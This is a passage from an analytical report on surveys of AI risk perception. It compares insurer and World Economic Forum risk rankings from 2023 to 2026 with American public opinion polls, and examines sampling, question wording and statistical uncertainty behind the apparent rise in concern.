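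AI experts have no comparable measurements for the largest dangers. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, such as misaligned AI and extreme concentrations of power. Researchers who have thought more about AI risk are more worried, which resembles the link between expertise and agreement in climate science. But without separate evidence, nobody can tell whether they are more worried because they are better informed or because they were more worried from the start.

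Forecasts of some smaller AI risks can be checked against records. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast among LEAP's experts for 2026 is $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's 2026 total will show how close the forecasts were, but not how much of the loss AI caused.

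## Business risk surveys on AI, 2023 to 2026

Insurers, brokers and corporate risk managers deal with AI as one danger among dozens. Three large annual surveys ask people like them which dangers matter most. Unlike many surveys of AI experts, these don't ask for probabilities. AI moved up in the latest edition of each, so risk specialists seem to have become more worried about it.

### Who answers, and how the ranks are made

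The World Economic Forum surveys its own network of people in business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society. It received 1,564 responses for its 2026 report and used 1,302, after removing duplicates and responses completed in less than two minutes. Allianz asks risk management experts about companies' main concerns for the year ahead.

The third survey comes from the French insurer AXA. Its *Future Risks Report* (2025) covered 3,595 experts and, separately, 23,000 members of the public. Its *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) covered 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public.

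| | Forum | Allianz | AXA experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | 12 August to 22 September 2025 | Before publication in January 2026 | 21 May to 18 June 2025, for the 2025 edition |
| Period they considered | 2026, the next two years and the next ten | The year ahead | The next five to ten years |
| What they did | Picked one of 33 risks for 2026, then rated the severity of each from 1 to 7 for the longer periods | Picked up to three risks | Picked five of 25 risks and put them in order (from a list of 20 in 2026) |
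| Basis of the rank | Number of picks for 2026, average severity for the longer periods | Share of responses | Points, from five for a first choice to one for a fifth |

AXA's expert ranking is close to a staff survey of one multinational insurer, since 82% of the experts who answered in 2025 worked for AXA. The company sent out the survey link itself and counted all staff who replied as experts, whatever their expertise. Ipsos' *Future Risks Survey 2025* (2025) shows that only 15% of these staff worked in risk management, although AXA's report describes them as mainly in that field. Risk management was still the largest of many groups, and another 12% worked in distribution and marketing. Of the experts from outside AXA, 48% were brokers, 21% were corporate clients, and only 9%, about 58 people, had no relationship with the company.

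The public half of AXA's survey has a different weakness, because it did not use a probability sample. The polling company Ipsos drew respondents from its online panel and set quotas for age, gender, occupation, region and size of town.

### Where AI ranked

The table compares the last two editions of each survey.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz, year ahead | 10th | 2nd (32% of responses) |
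| Forum, current year | Outside the top ten | 8th (4% of respondents) |
| Forum, ten years ahead | 6th | 5th |
| AXA experts, five to ten years ahead | 4th | 1st |
| AXA public, five to ten years ahead | 7th | 2nd |

AXA's experts had also ranked AI fourth in 2023 and 2024. The public ranked it outside the top ten in 2023 and tenth in 2024.

The years in the titles don't show when people answered. The Forum finished collecting answers for its 2026 report in September 2025, only three months after AXA finished its 2025 survey, in which AI stayed in fourth place. If all three surveys picked up the same rise in concern, most of it probably came after June 2025, and the Forum's respondents may have answered too early to show much of it. That is consistent with AI moving only a little in the Forum's ranking and a lot in the other two. But the figures would look much the same if the Forum's network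 were less concerned about AI.

The surveys also differ in what "AI" covers. Allianz describes AI as a source of operational, legal and reputational risk for companies. In AXA's 2025 survey, 43% of the experts who chose AI said their main concern was advanced AI threatening human interests and rights.

### Two time horizons are not two dates

Respondents to the survey in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked AI 30th out of 33 risks for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. The report's summary correctly describes this as the sharpest increase in rank between the short and the long term. Because both ranks come from the same people in the same weeks, the increase means they expect AI to become a bigger problem. It doesn't show that they worry about it more than they did a year earlier.

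Another risk on the list shows that comparing horizons can give a different result from comparing surveys. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes trade wars and sanctions, ranked first over two years and 19th over ten. Its two-year rank had climbed eight places since the previous survey. Someone who mistook the horizons for dates would wrongly report that concern had collapsed.

When each survey is properly compared with the one before, the World Economic Forum's evidence of rising concern about AI is thin. The ten-year rank rose by one place. The two-year rank could have risen by at most three places, because the risk was 30th on a list of 33. The Forum suggests that respondents see the dangers of AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Respondents were also fairly relaxed about technology in general, with 32% expecting the next two years to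 be calm or stable.

The remaining change is that AI entered the top ten for the current year. AI ranked eighth with 4% of respondents, or about 52 people, while the risk in tenth place had 3%, or about 39. Even if this had been a random sample, the margin of error on AI's share would be 1.1 percentage points, so the difference between eighth place and eleventh could easily be due to chance.

The same survey ranked AI eighth for 2026 and 30th for the next two years, using a different method for each ranking. The 2026 ranking counts only each person's top choice, so a small group with a strong view can move a risk up many places. The two-year ranking averages everyone's ratings, including those of the many people who think AI will do little harm by 2028.

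### How a rank can move while its score does not

A risk can climb a ranking just because concern about other risks has fallen. In AXA's scoring, AI could have risen from fourth to first without gaining any points if the three risks above it had lost enough points to risks further down the list.

A similar effect may have contributed to AXA's result. In 2025 the top six risks kept their ranks, but AXA reported that several had moved closer to climate change, which ranked first. When the top risks have similar scores, a small shift in opinion can reorder them. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' new top ten as ranks without points, so a reader can't tell how much of AI's climb came from a rise in its own score.

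Drops by other risks helped AI in the Forum's ranking too. The share of respondents who chose extreme weather as the top risk for the current year fell six points to 8%, and critical change to Earth systems dropped from seventh place to 13th, freeing a place in the top ten.

A risk's score can also change while its rank stays the same. Allianz ranked changes in legislation and regulation fourth in both years, although more respondents chose that risk in 2026.

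AXA's large changes to its list of risks are a further problem. It cut the list from 25 risks to 20 and added social fragmentation, so at least six of the old options disappeared or merged with others. The 2025 list had included three risks closely related to AI: disruptive technologies, smart and autonomous systems, and ethical risks in the use of technology. The last of these had ranked eighth among experts in the Americas. If AXA removed or merged any of the three, some people who would have chosen them probably chose AI instead. The public answered from the shortened list too, so AI's rise from seventh to second in the public's ranking can't rule this out. By Stimson's standard of comparability, described earlier, the 2026 ranking begins a new series.

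The mix of respondents changed as well. In 2025, AXA's experts ranked AI second in Africa, third in Asia and the Americas, and fifth in Europe, which supplied nearly half of the experts. The 2026 survey had about 750 more experts and five more countries or regions. If most of the added experts were from outside Europe, AI's global rank could have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

Answers to AXA's follow-up questions show little sign of growing alarm among the experts who chose AI. Of these experts, 59% called it a rapidly emerging risk in 2024, 56% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The share who thought public authorities were well prepared for it was 11% in 2024 and 2025, and 9% in 2026. This is weak evidence against a rise in concern, because experts who chose AI for the first time in 2026 may have been less alarmed than those who had chosen it before, and others may have switched their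 answer from "rapidly emerging" to "already there".

The Forum changed only one label, from "cyber espionage and warfare" to "cyber insecurity". The renamed risk then entered the top ten for the current year, one place behind AI. The Forum says the concept stayed broadly the same, but the new name clearly covers more, including ordinary crime. The broader name may therefore explain why one of the two new technological risks entered the top ten.

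Allianz's result is the hardest to dismiss. AI came second in the Americas, in Asia Pacific, and in Africa and the Middle East, and third in Europe, and it reached the top three among large, mid-sized and small firms. Neither an unlucky sample nor a few more respondents from one region would produce that pattern. At 32%, AI was also well above the lower-ranked risks, which are so closely grouped that a point or two can move one several ranks. However, Allianz's announcement gives no share for 2025, so the size of the rise is unknown. AI also drew attention because it rose the most, and the biggest rise in a survey is usually somewhat overstated. The comparison holds only if Allianz offered AI under the same label in both years. A switch from a broad label such as "new technologies" to plain "artificial intelligence" could attract many extra votes by itself.

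### How separate the surveys are

The three organisations recruit their respondents separately, but from overlapping groups. Brokers made up almost half of AXA's outside experts, and a broker who places business with both AXA and Allianz could answer both insurers' surveys. The World Economic Forum thanks the Institute of Risk Management for help with its survey, so some risk managers may have answered both the Forum's survey and Allianz's. According to Insurance Post's *AI-driven false information tops short-term risks ranking*, the Forum produced an earlier edition in partnership with the insurer Zurich and the broker Marsh McLennan.

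Shared reading would matter more than a few people answering both surveys. Risk specialists follow the same trade press and read one another's rankings. If AXA ran its 2026 survey in May and June as usual, its respondents answered about four months after Allianz announced that AI was the second-biggest business risk in the world, news that people who work in insurance could hardly have missed.

AXA's staff, who gave most of the answers, also shared an experience that outsiders did not. In its 2025 report, the company described a programme to scale up AI across the whole group, with training for employees. Such a programme gives staff reasons to think about AI, and perhaps to worry about their jobs.

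Insurers also have a commercial interest in the results. Rosanes (2026), in *AI tops AXA's risk ranking*, linked the new ranking to clients who were asking whether their policies cover losses from generative AI. Claims Journal (2024) reports that 74% of the corporate clients and commercial partners in AXA's 2024 survey expected insurers to help manage and transfer the risks of innovative solutions. In 2025, 89% of AXA's experts agreed that insurers have an important role in protecting against future risks, which is unsurprising because four out of five of those experts worked for insurers.

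Insurers' interest in selling cover better explains a high level of concern than a rise in concern. They wanted to sell cover in 2024 as much as in 2026, and a constant bias has little effect on a trend. This interest could still have contributed to the rise if insurers began to promote AI cover during those years.

The United Nations, which doesn't sell insurance, runs a similar survey. Its 2026 edition covered 1,300 people in government, business, civil society and the UN system. The UN says that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, rose sharply. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) gives the comparison year as 2024 and lists the largest changes in how soon people expected each risk to strike. Large-scale war moved up 16 places and a breakdown of cybersecurity moved up seven, but AI was not among the large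 increases listed. So respondents came to see AI as a more important risk, but not necessarily a much more imminent one, which resembles the gap between the Forum's two-year and ten-year results. However, the UN and the Forum survey similar kinds of people, and some may have answered both surveys.

If the correlation between each pair of business surveys is between 0.2 and 0.7, the range suggested earlier for two risk surveys, the three together would provide as much evidence as 1.25 to 2.1 independent surveys. The overlaps between them suggest a number closer to 1.25. The calculation assumes that all three surveys measure the same thing equally well, which they don't.

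### Losses and incidents as an outside check

Intelligent Insurer's headline, *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*, presents AXA's ranking of opinions as a fact about the threat. Insurers can check that kind of statement against the claims they receive. In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* acknowledged that clearly confirmed AI losses remained limited. Judged on claims alone, AI would not be among the most significant causes of loss. Allianz's respondents had ranked their concerns for 2026, and halfway through that year losses did not yet match the ranking. Allianz's admission carries some weight because it does not help the company sell insurance.

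Allianz says claims may understate the danger, partly because AI's part in a loss is often impossible to prove. A chatbot or a fluent criminal may have written a convincing phishing email, and the insurer pays the same claim either way. AI already appears in several kinds of dispute, including lawsuits over the data used to train language models and claims against directors who exaggerated what their company's AI could do.

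The second reason is that losses tend to lag behind the adoption of a technology. Suppose AI losses double every year and take two years to become confirmed claims. An insurer's confirmed claims would reflect only a quarter of the current rate of losses, but they would also double every year. This lag can explain why claims are few, but if the danger has been growing for some time, claims should by now be growing too. Allianz says that incidents and lawsuits are increasing worldwide but gives no figures.

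A database that collects AI incidents from news reports will grow when journalists become more interested in AI, much as police figures grow when victims become more willing to report crimes. Wider use can also increase the number of incidents, even if each use becomes safer. If twice as many firms adopt AI and the rate of incidents per firm falls by a quarter, the total still rises by half. That is a real increase in harm to society, even though the risk to a firm deciding whether to adopt AI has fallen.

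The shortage of confirmed losses is therefore only mild evidence against a growing danger. Suppose there was a 70% chance of seeing so few confirmed losses by mid-2026 if the danger had grown, and a 90% chance if it had not. Someone who started out 50% confident that the danger had grown would then be 44% confident. The shortage is even weaker evidence about the risk over AXA's five to ten years or up to the Forum's 2036, and it is no evidence about a catastrophe that would leave no trace in claims beforehand.

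### Whether such rankings give warning

Risk specialists might still foresee a danger before it causes losses. COVID-19 is one test of this, and as described earlier, neither the Forum nor Allianz gave much warning of it. AXA's experts did a little better. The table shows where they ranked pandemics and AI.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
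| Pandemics | 10th | 8th | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 9th | 9th | Below 10th | Below 10th |
| AI and big data | 6th | 6th | Below 10th | 10th | Below 10th | 4th | 4th | 4th | 1st |

In 2019, AXA's experts considered AI a bigger risk than a pandemic. Their concern about pandemics peaked in the year of the outbreak and then faded. It also faded in the UN's survey, where the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk by 2026. These rankings are not evidence that the biological danger itself has shrunk that much. Energy risks followed a similar pattern. They were outside the AXA experts' top ten in 2021, rose to fourth in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and slipped to eighth by 2025.

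It would be unfair to call eighth place a failed forecast, since AXA asks about the next five to ten years and a pandemic did arrive in that period. Ranking it below cyberattacks in 2019 may even have been reasonable given what people knew. But the low rank gave companies no particular reason to prepare, and the high rank came when they already knew about the risk.

AI differs from both cases because it rose in the rankings without a disaster. It jumped to fourth place in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and to first while confirmed losses were still few. This rise could be the kind of early warning that the surveys failed to give about COVID-19, or it could reflect how much people were hearing about AI and using it at work. One missed pandemic shows that a low rank offers little reassurance. Judging how far to trust a high rank would require going through the old rankings,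 picking out the risks that rose before any harm occurred, and counting how many turned out to matter.

### A verdict on each meaning of the trend

Allianz's and AXA's respondents ranked AI higher in 2026 than in 2025, so the trend is genuine in the narrowest sense, that their answers changed. The Forum's respondents barely changed AI's rank, and its one-place rise in their ten-year outlook is too small to confirm the trend.

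Concern about AI has probably risen among risk specialists in general. Allianz found the jump in every region and size of firm, and a UN survey, which had no insurer behind it, found greater concern in a different group. AXA's first-place ranking is weaker evidence than its headline suggests, because the list of risks was shortened and a share of the respondents worked for AXA. These surveys don't show how much concern rose. Close to half of Allianz's respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite, so the rise in concern doesn't mean that specialists have turned against AI.

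The rankings are almost worthless as evidence of whether AI itself became more dangerous. Risk specialists would probably have moved AI up their lists in these years whether or not the danger was growing, because their companies were adopting it and their trade press covered it heavily. The claims data are not yet enough to settle the question. An argument that the danger has grown would need to be based on what AI systems can now do and what has gone wrong with them.

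## American opinion surveys on AI, 2021 to 2026

Surveys of the American public have two advantages over the business rankings. Several organisations recruit their respondents at random, and they report the share of people who hold a view instead of a ranking. In 2026 these surveys agreed well on how Americans felt about AI, but much less on how those feelings had changed.

### Five surveys of the same public

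All five surveys that Roser compared in November 2026 found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The table gives the main result of each.

| Survey | What people answered | Dates in 2026 and method | Respondents | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 22–28 June, online panel | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
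| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 4–11 May, online panel | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day life | 19–23 March, telephone | 1,397 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Annenberg | Whether AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative or positive | 16 June–19 July, online panel | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Ipsos | Whether AI is bad or good for society | 9–13 October, online panel | 2,545 | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

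Chance can't explain this agreement, because even the smallest gap, 15 points in the Ipsos poll, is well above its margin of error of about four points. A single slanted phrase can't explain it either, because the five questions share little wording. Polls outside Roser's list found the same imbalance, including an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a positive one (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*).

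All five surveys still depend on people who are willing to answer, and people who dislike AI may be more willing. If the public were evenly divided, people with negative views would have to be 1.4 times as likely to answer as people with positive views to produce the Ipsos result. The ratio would be 1.6 for Quinnipiac, 2.2 for Annenberg, 4.3 for Gallup and 5.8 for Pew. In the vaccination surveys of 2021, vaccinated people were about twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. A bias that large could produce the Ipsos and Quinnipiac results, but not the Gallup or Pew results.

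Pew's ratio of almost six to one makes the public look more lopsided than it is. In the surveys with a middle answer, only 9% to 18% of people chose the positive side, compared with 34% and 42% in the surveys without one. Many people in the middle seem to lean positive when they have to choose. The wording of the middle answer may matter too. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as a middle answer, and 47% of people expected AI's effects on society to be negative, while 16% expected them to be positive. About three weeks later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) offered "neither positive nor negative" instead, with milder labels for the other answers. The negative share was almost the same, at 46%, but the positive share was 31%.

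The result holds for those five questions but not for every question about AI, although Roser's title says "no matter how you ask". According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), the Ipsos respondents split 50% to 49% over whether AI was good or bad for them personally. YouGov's respondents were also close to evenly split about their own lives, with 31% expecting positive effects and 28% negative ones. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 57% expected AI to help medical research, while 16% expected it to do harm. The five surveys are strong evidence that more Americans think AI is bad for the country than think it is good, but weaker evidence about how people see AI in their own lives.

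### Four series over time

Four organisations have repeated a question often enough to show a trend. Pew asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. YouGov asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be" positive, negative or neither. The table gives the percentage who chose a negative answer.

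| | Pew | Gallup | Quinnipiac | YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 (November) | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 38 (December) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 52 (August) | 40 (May) | – | – |
| 2024 | 51 | 31 (May) | – | 34 (December) |
| 2025 | 50 (June) | 31 (May) | 44 (April) | 40 (March), 41 (April), 47 (June) |
| 2026 | 52 (June) | 39 (May) | 55 (March) | 49 (January), 46 (April) |

Pew's figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and Gallup's latest figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026). YouGov's figures are weaker evidence than the other three series because YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

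Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* presents Gallup's latest increase as part of a shift that other surveys had also found. That is fair for the past year, but Pew's figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and Gallup's was one point lower.

### Pew's jump in 2023

Nearly all of the 15-point increase in concern that Pew has measured since 2021 came in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Alec Tyson of Pew called it "a notable shift in public opinion" (TechNewsWorld, 2023). Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, so a few unusual respondents could not have caused the increase.

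A change in the question's wording is a more serious worry. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which it first defined briefly, giving recognising speech and pictures as examples. These fairly harmless examples may have kept concern down. But 2021 is the only year for which Roser notes different wording. If Pew had already dropped the old introduction by December 2022, the change can't explain any of the jump that followed.

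The old introduction could still distort the comparison with 2021. If it lowered the result by five points, 42% would have been more concerned than excited in 2021 with the new wording, and the rise to 2026 would be ten points instead of 15. The introduction would have had to lower the result by 15 points to account for the whole rise. Concern would then have dropped from 52% in 2021 to 38% by the end of 2022 and returned to 52% the following summer, which is hard to believe.

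A change in who responded is also unlikely to explain the rise in concern. If opinion had stayed the same, concerned people's response rate, relative to everyone else's, would have had to grow almost 1.8-fold in eight months. In October 2012, a shift of less than 1.2-fold was enough to produce the false swing against Obama. Pew also surveys a standing panel, so it does not depend on strangers' willingness to take part in the way most of the 2012 polls did.

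Some of the rise may still come from a shift in what people understood by "AI", from robots towards chatbots.

### Agreement about the young, disagreement about everyone else

From 2023 to 2025, Pew's figure fell by two points and Gallup's by nine. The seven-point difference is well above its margin of error of about four points, so chance alone can't explain it. All of Gallup's fall came in the first year. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes most of it to people over 30.

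Both organisations publish separate figures for adults under 30, and those figures agree remarkably well.

| Negative answers among adults aged 18 to 29 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 | +13 |
| Gallup | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 | +17 |

Both series fall by three points in 2024 and then rise in each of the next two years. If about one in six respondents was under 30, as in Annenberg's survey, the margin of error for the change is roughly six points for Pew and eight for Gallup, so both increases are too large to be chance. The increases are also fairly close in size.

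In 2025, young adults were the age group least likely to give the negative answer in Pew's survey, but the most likely in Gallup's (2025) results. Pew's question may bring out a general unease that is more common among older people. Whatever caused the difference seems to have been stable enough not to distort the trend among young adults.

The difference between the two surveys' national trends must therefore come from people aged 30 and over. Assuming under-30s are about a fifth of adults, Gallup's figure for this older group fell by roughly 13 points between 2023 and 2025, while Pew's fell by three or four. Over the following year, Gallup's figure rose by about seven points and Pew's hardly changed.

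Different questions could produce this pattern even if both surveys were accurate. Gallup asks what AI does now, while Pew asks how people feel about its spread. Someone who tries a chatbot and finds it harmless may stop saying that AI does more harm than good but still dislike seeing it everywhere. Gallup's other results fit this explanation. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. The explanation is still a guess, because nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions.

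### The rise since spring 2025

All four series are higher in 2026 than in spring or early summer 2025, but by different amounts. The table gives each change in percentage points, with its margin of error. Mahoning Matters gives Pew's margin for 2025 as 1.6 points. The margins for Pew's 2023 and 2026 surveys and for Gallup's 2026 survey are estimates, scaled from 2025 by sample size.

| Period | Pew | Gallup | Quinnipiac | YouGov |
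|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | −2 (± 1.9) | −9 (± 3.3) | – | – |
| 2025 to 2026 | +2 (± 2.5) | +8 (± 3.9) | +11 (± 4.5) | +5 (± 5.6), April to April |
| 2023 to 2026 | 0 (± 2.2) | −1 (± 3.2) | – | – |

Chance could easily explain Pew's two-point rise but not Gallup's eight-point rise. The difference between the two rises is six points, with a margin of error of about 4.6, so the surveys probably also disagree about the size of the rise. That result is close enough that rounding to whole numbers could change it.

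Quinnipiac found the largest increase, but changes in the interview may have inflated it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked how excited and then how concerned people were about AI before asking about harm. In the 2025 survey of the same title, they had not asked about concern beforehand. Someone who has just called themselves "very concerned" may feel some pressure to give a matching answer. The share with no opinion also fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose eight points, from 54% to 62%, compared with 11 points among all respondents.

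YouGov's series suggests an earlier date for the change. Its respondents were evenly split in December 2024, when 35% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 34% expected negative ones (YouGov 2025). *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), a survey by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, found a similar split in spring 2024, with 38% expecting AI to make things better for society and 35% expecting it to make them worse. In YouGov's series, negative views had reached 47% by the end of June 2025 (YouGov 2025). They have hardly changed since, and YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reports 49% for January 2026.

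Timing explains only part of the disagreement between the surveys. If opinion shifted in the first half of 2025, comparisons that start in April or May of that year would show a rise by 2026, and those that start in June would not. This roughly matches the results, since Quinnipiac and Gallup, which start in April and May, show a rise and Pew, which starts in June, does not. But the same shift should have raised Pew's figure between 2024 and 2025, and that figure fell by a point.

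The best evidence about the most recent months comes from repeat interviews. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 people, 93% of the original sample, who answered in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Over the same months, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same people, which shows that the survey could detect a change. Any general worsening of opinion about AI had therefore probably slowed or stopped by spring 2026.

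Expectations about jobs show a more consistent rise.

| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Earlier | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% | +7 |
| Gallup, over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% | +6 |
| Quinnipiac | 56% (2025) | 70% | +14 |

These questions all name the same consequence, so respondents are less likely to have different things in mind. The increase among under-30s was again similar, from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys and from 62% to 75% in Gallup's. YouGov's polls don't fit this pattern. The share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while views of AI's effect on society were getting worse. It had risen to 41% by April 2026.

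The public's nearly flat forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel don't contradict this rise, because they measured only the size of AI's impact.

### How confident to be

It is reasonable to be about 95% confident that Americans are more negative about AI than they were in 2021. Of the four survey series, only Pew's goes back that far. The other three agree with Pew about the level in 2026 but can't be used to check the 2021 level. This confidence is based on Pew's jump, which is large, appears in every age group, and is bigger than any plausible error could cause.

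The evidence that Americans have become more negative since 2023 is much weaker. Only Pew and Gallup cover the whole period, and their changes average −0.5 points. To estimate the precision of that average, we assume that each change has a typical error of two points shared by both surveys, a typical error of two points specific to that survey, and the sampling error in the table. Some shared error is likely because both surveys use online panels whose members follow the same news. Their different questions and their disagreement up to 2025 suggest that each also has its own errors.

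On these assumptions, the correlation between the two surveys' errors is about 0.4, so by the effective-number formula they are together as informative as 1.4 independent surveys. Their average then has a typical error of 2.6 points, so the true change could easily be a small rise or a small fall.

Chaining the surveys, as Stimson does with policy questions, gives a slightly different answer. The Pew and Gallup series fell by an average of 5.5 points from 2023 to 2025, and the four series rose by an average of 6.5 points over the next year, for a net rise of one point. Taking both estimates together, there is about a 50% chance that Americans are more negative than in 2023, and about a 15% chance that the rise is three points or more.

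Two narrower claims deserve more confidence. Adults under 30 have almost certainly become more negative about AI since 2023, because two separate panels show nearly the same trend. Negative views have also probably risen among all adults since spring 2025. The likelihood is about 90% rather than higher because Pew found only a small change and Quinnipiac changed its question order. In Pew's figures, the longer trend is so flat because the negative share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which offset much of the increase among young adults.

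### Data that would settle it

Pew and Gallup both use standing panels, so some panel members probably answered the same AI question in 2023 and 2026. Either organisation could publish how those people's answers changed. Annenberg's 1,241 repeat interviews gave a margin of error of 3.7 points for the change, and reducing it to two points would require interviewing about 4,200 people twice.

Re-interviewing adults surveyed in 2023 would show whether they had changed their minds, but it would miss changes in the population. People who were 15 in 2023 were adults by 2026 and would be missing from the sample. Because young adults' opinions were changing fastest, leaving out the newest adults could hide part of the trend. People who stay in a panel for three years may also differ from those who leave.

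Pew or Gallup could investigate why their results disagree by asking a random half of its panel Pew's question and the other half Gallup's, two years in a row. If answers to the two questions changed by different amounts, the wording would be responsible, but if they moved together, the disagreement would more likely come from differences between the panels. With a sample the size of Pew's in 2026, the margin of error for the difference between the two changes would be about 4.7 points before allowing for weighting, just small enough to detect a six-point gap.
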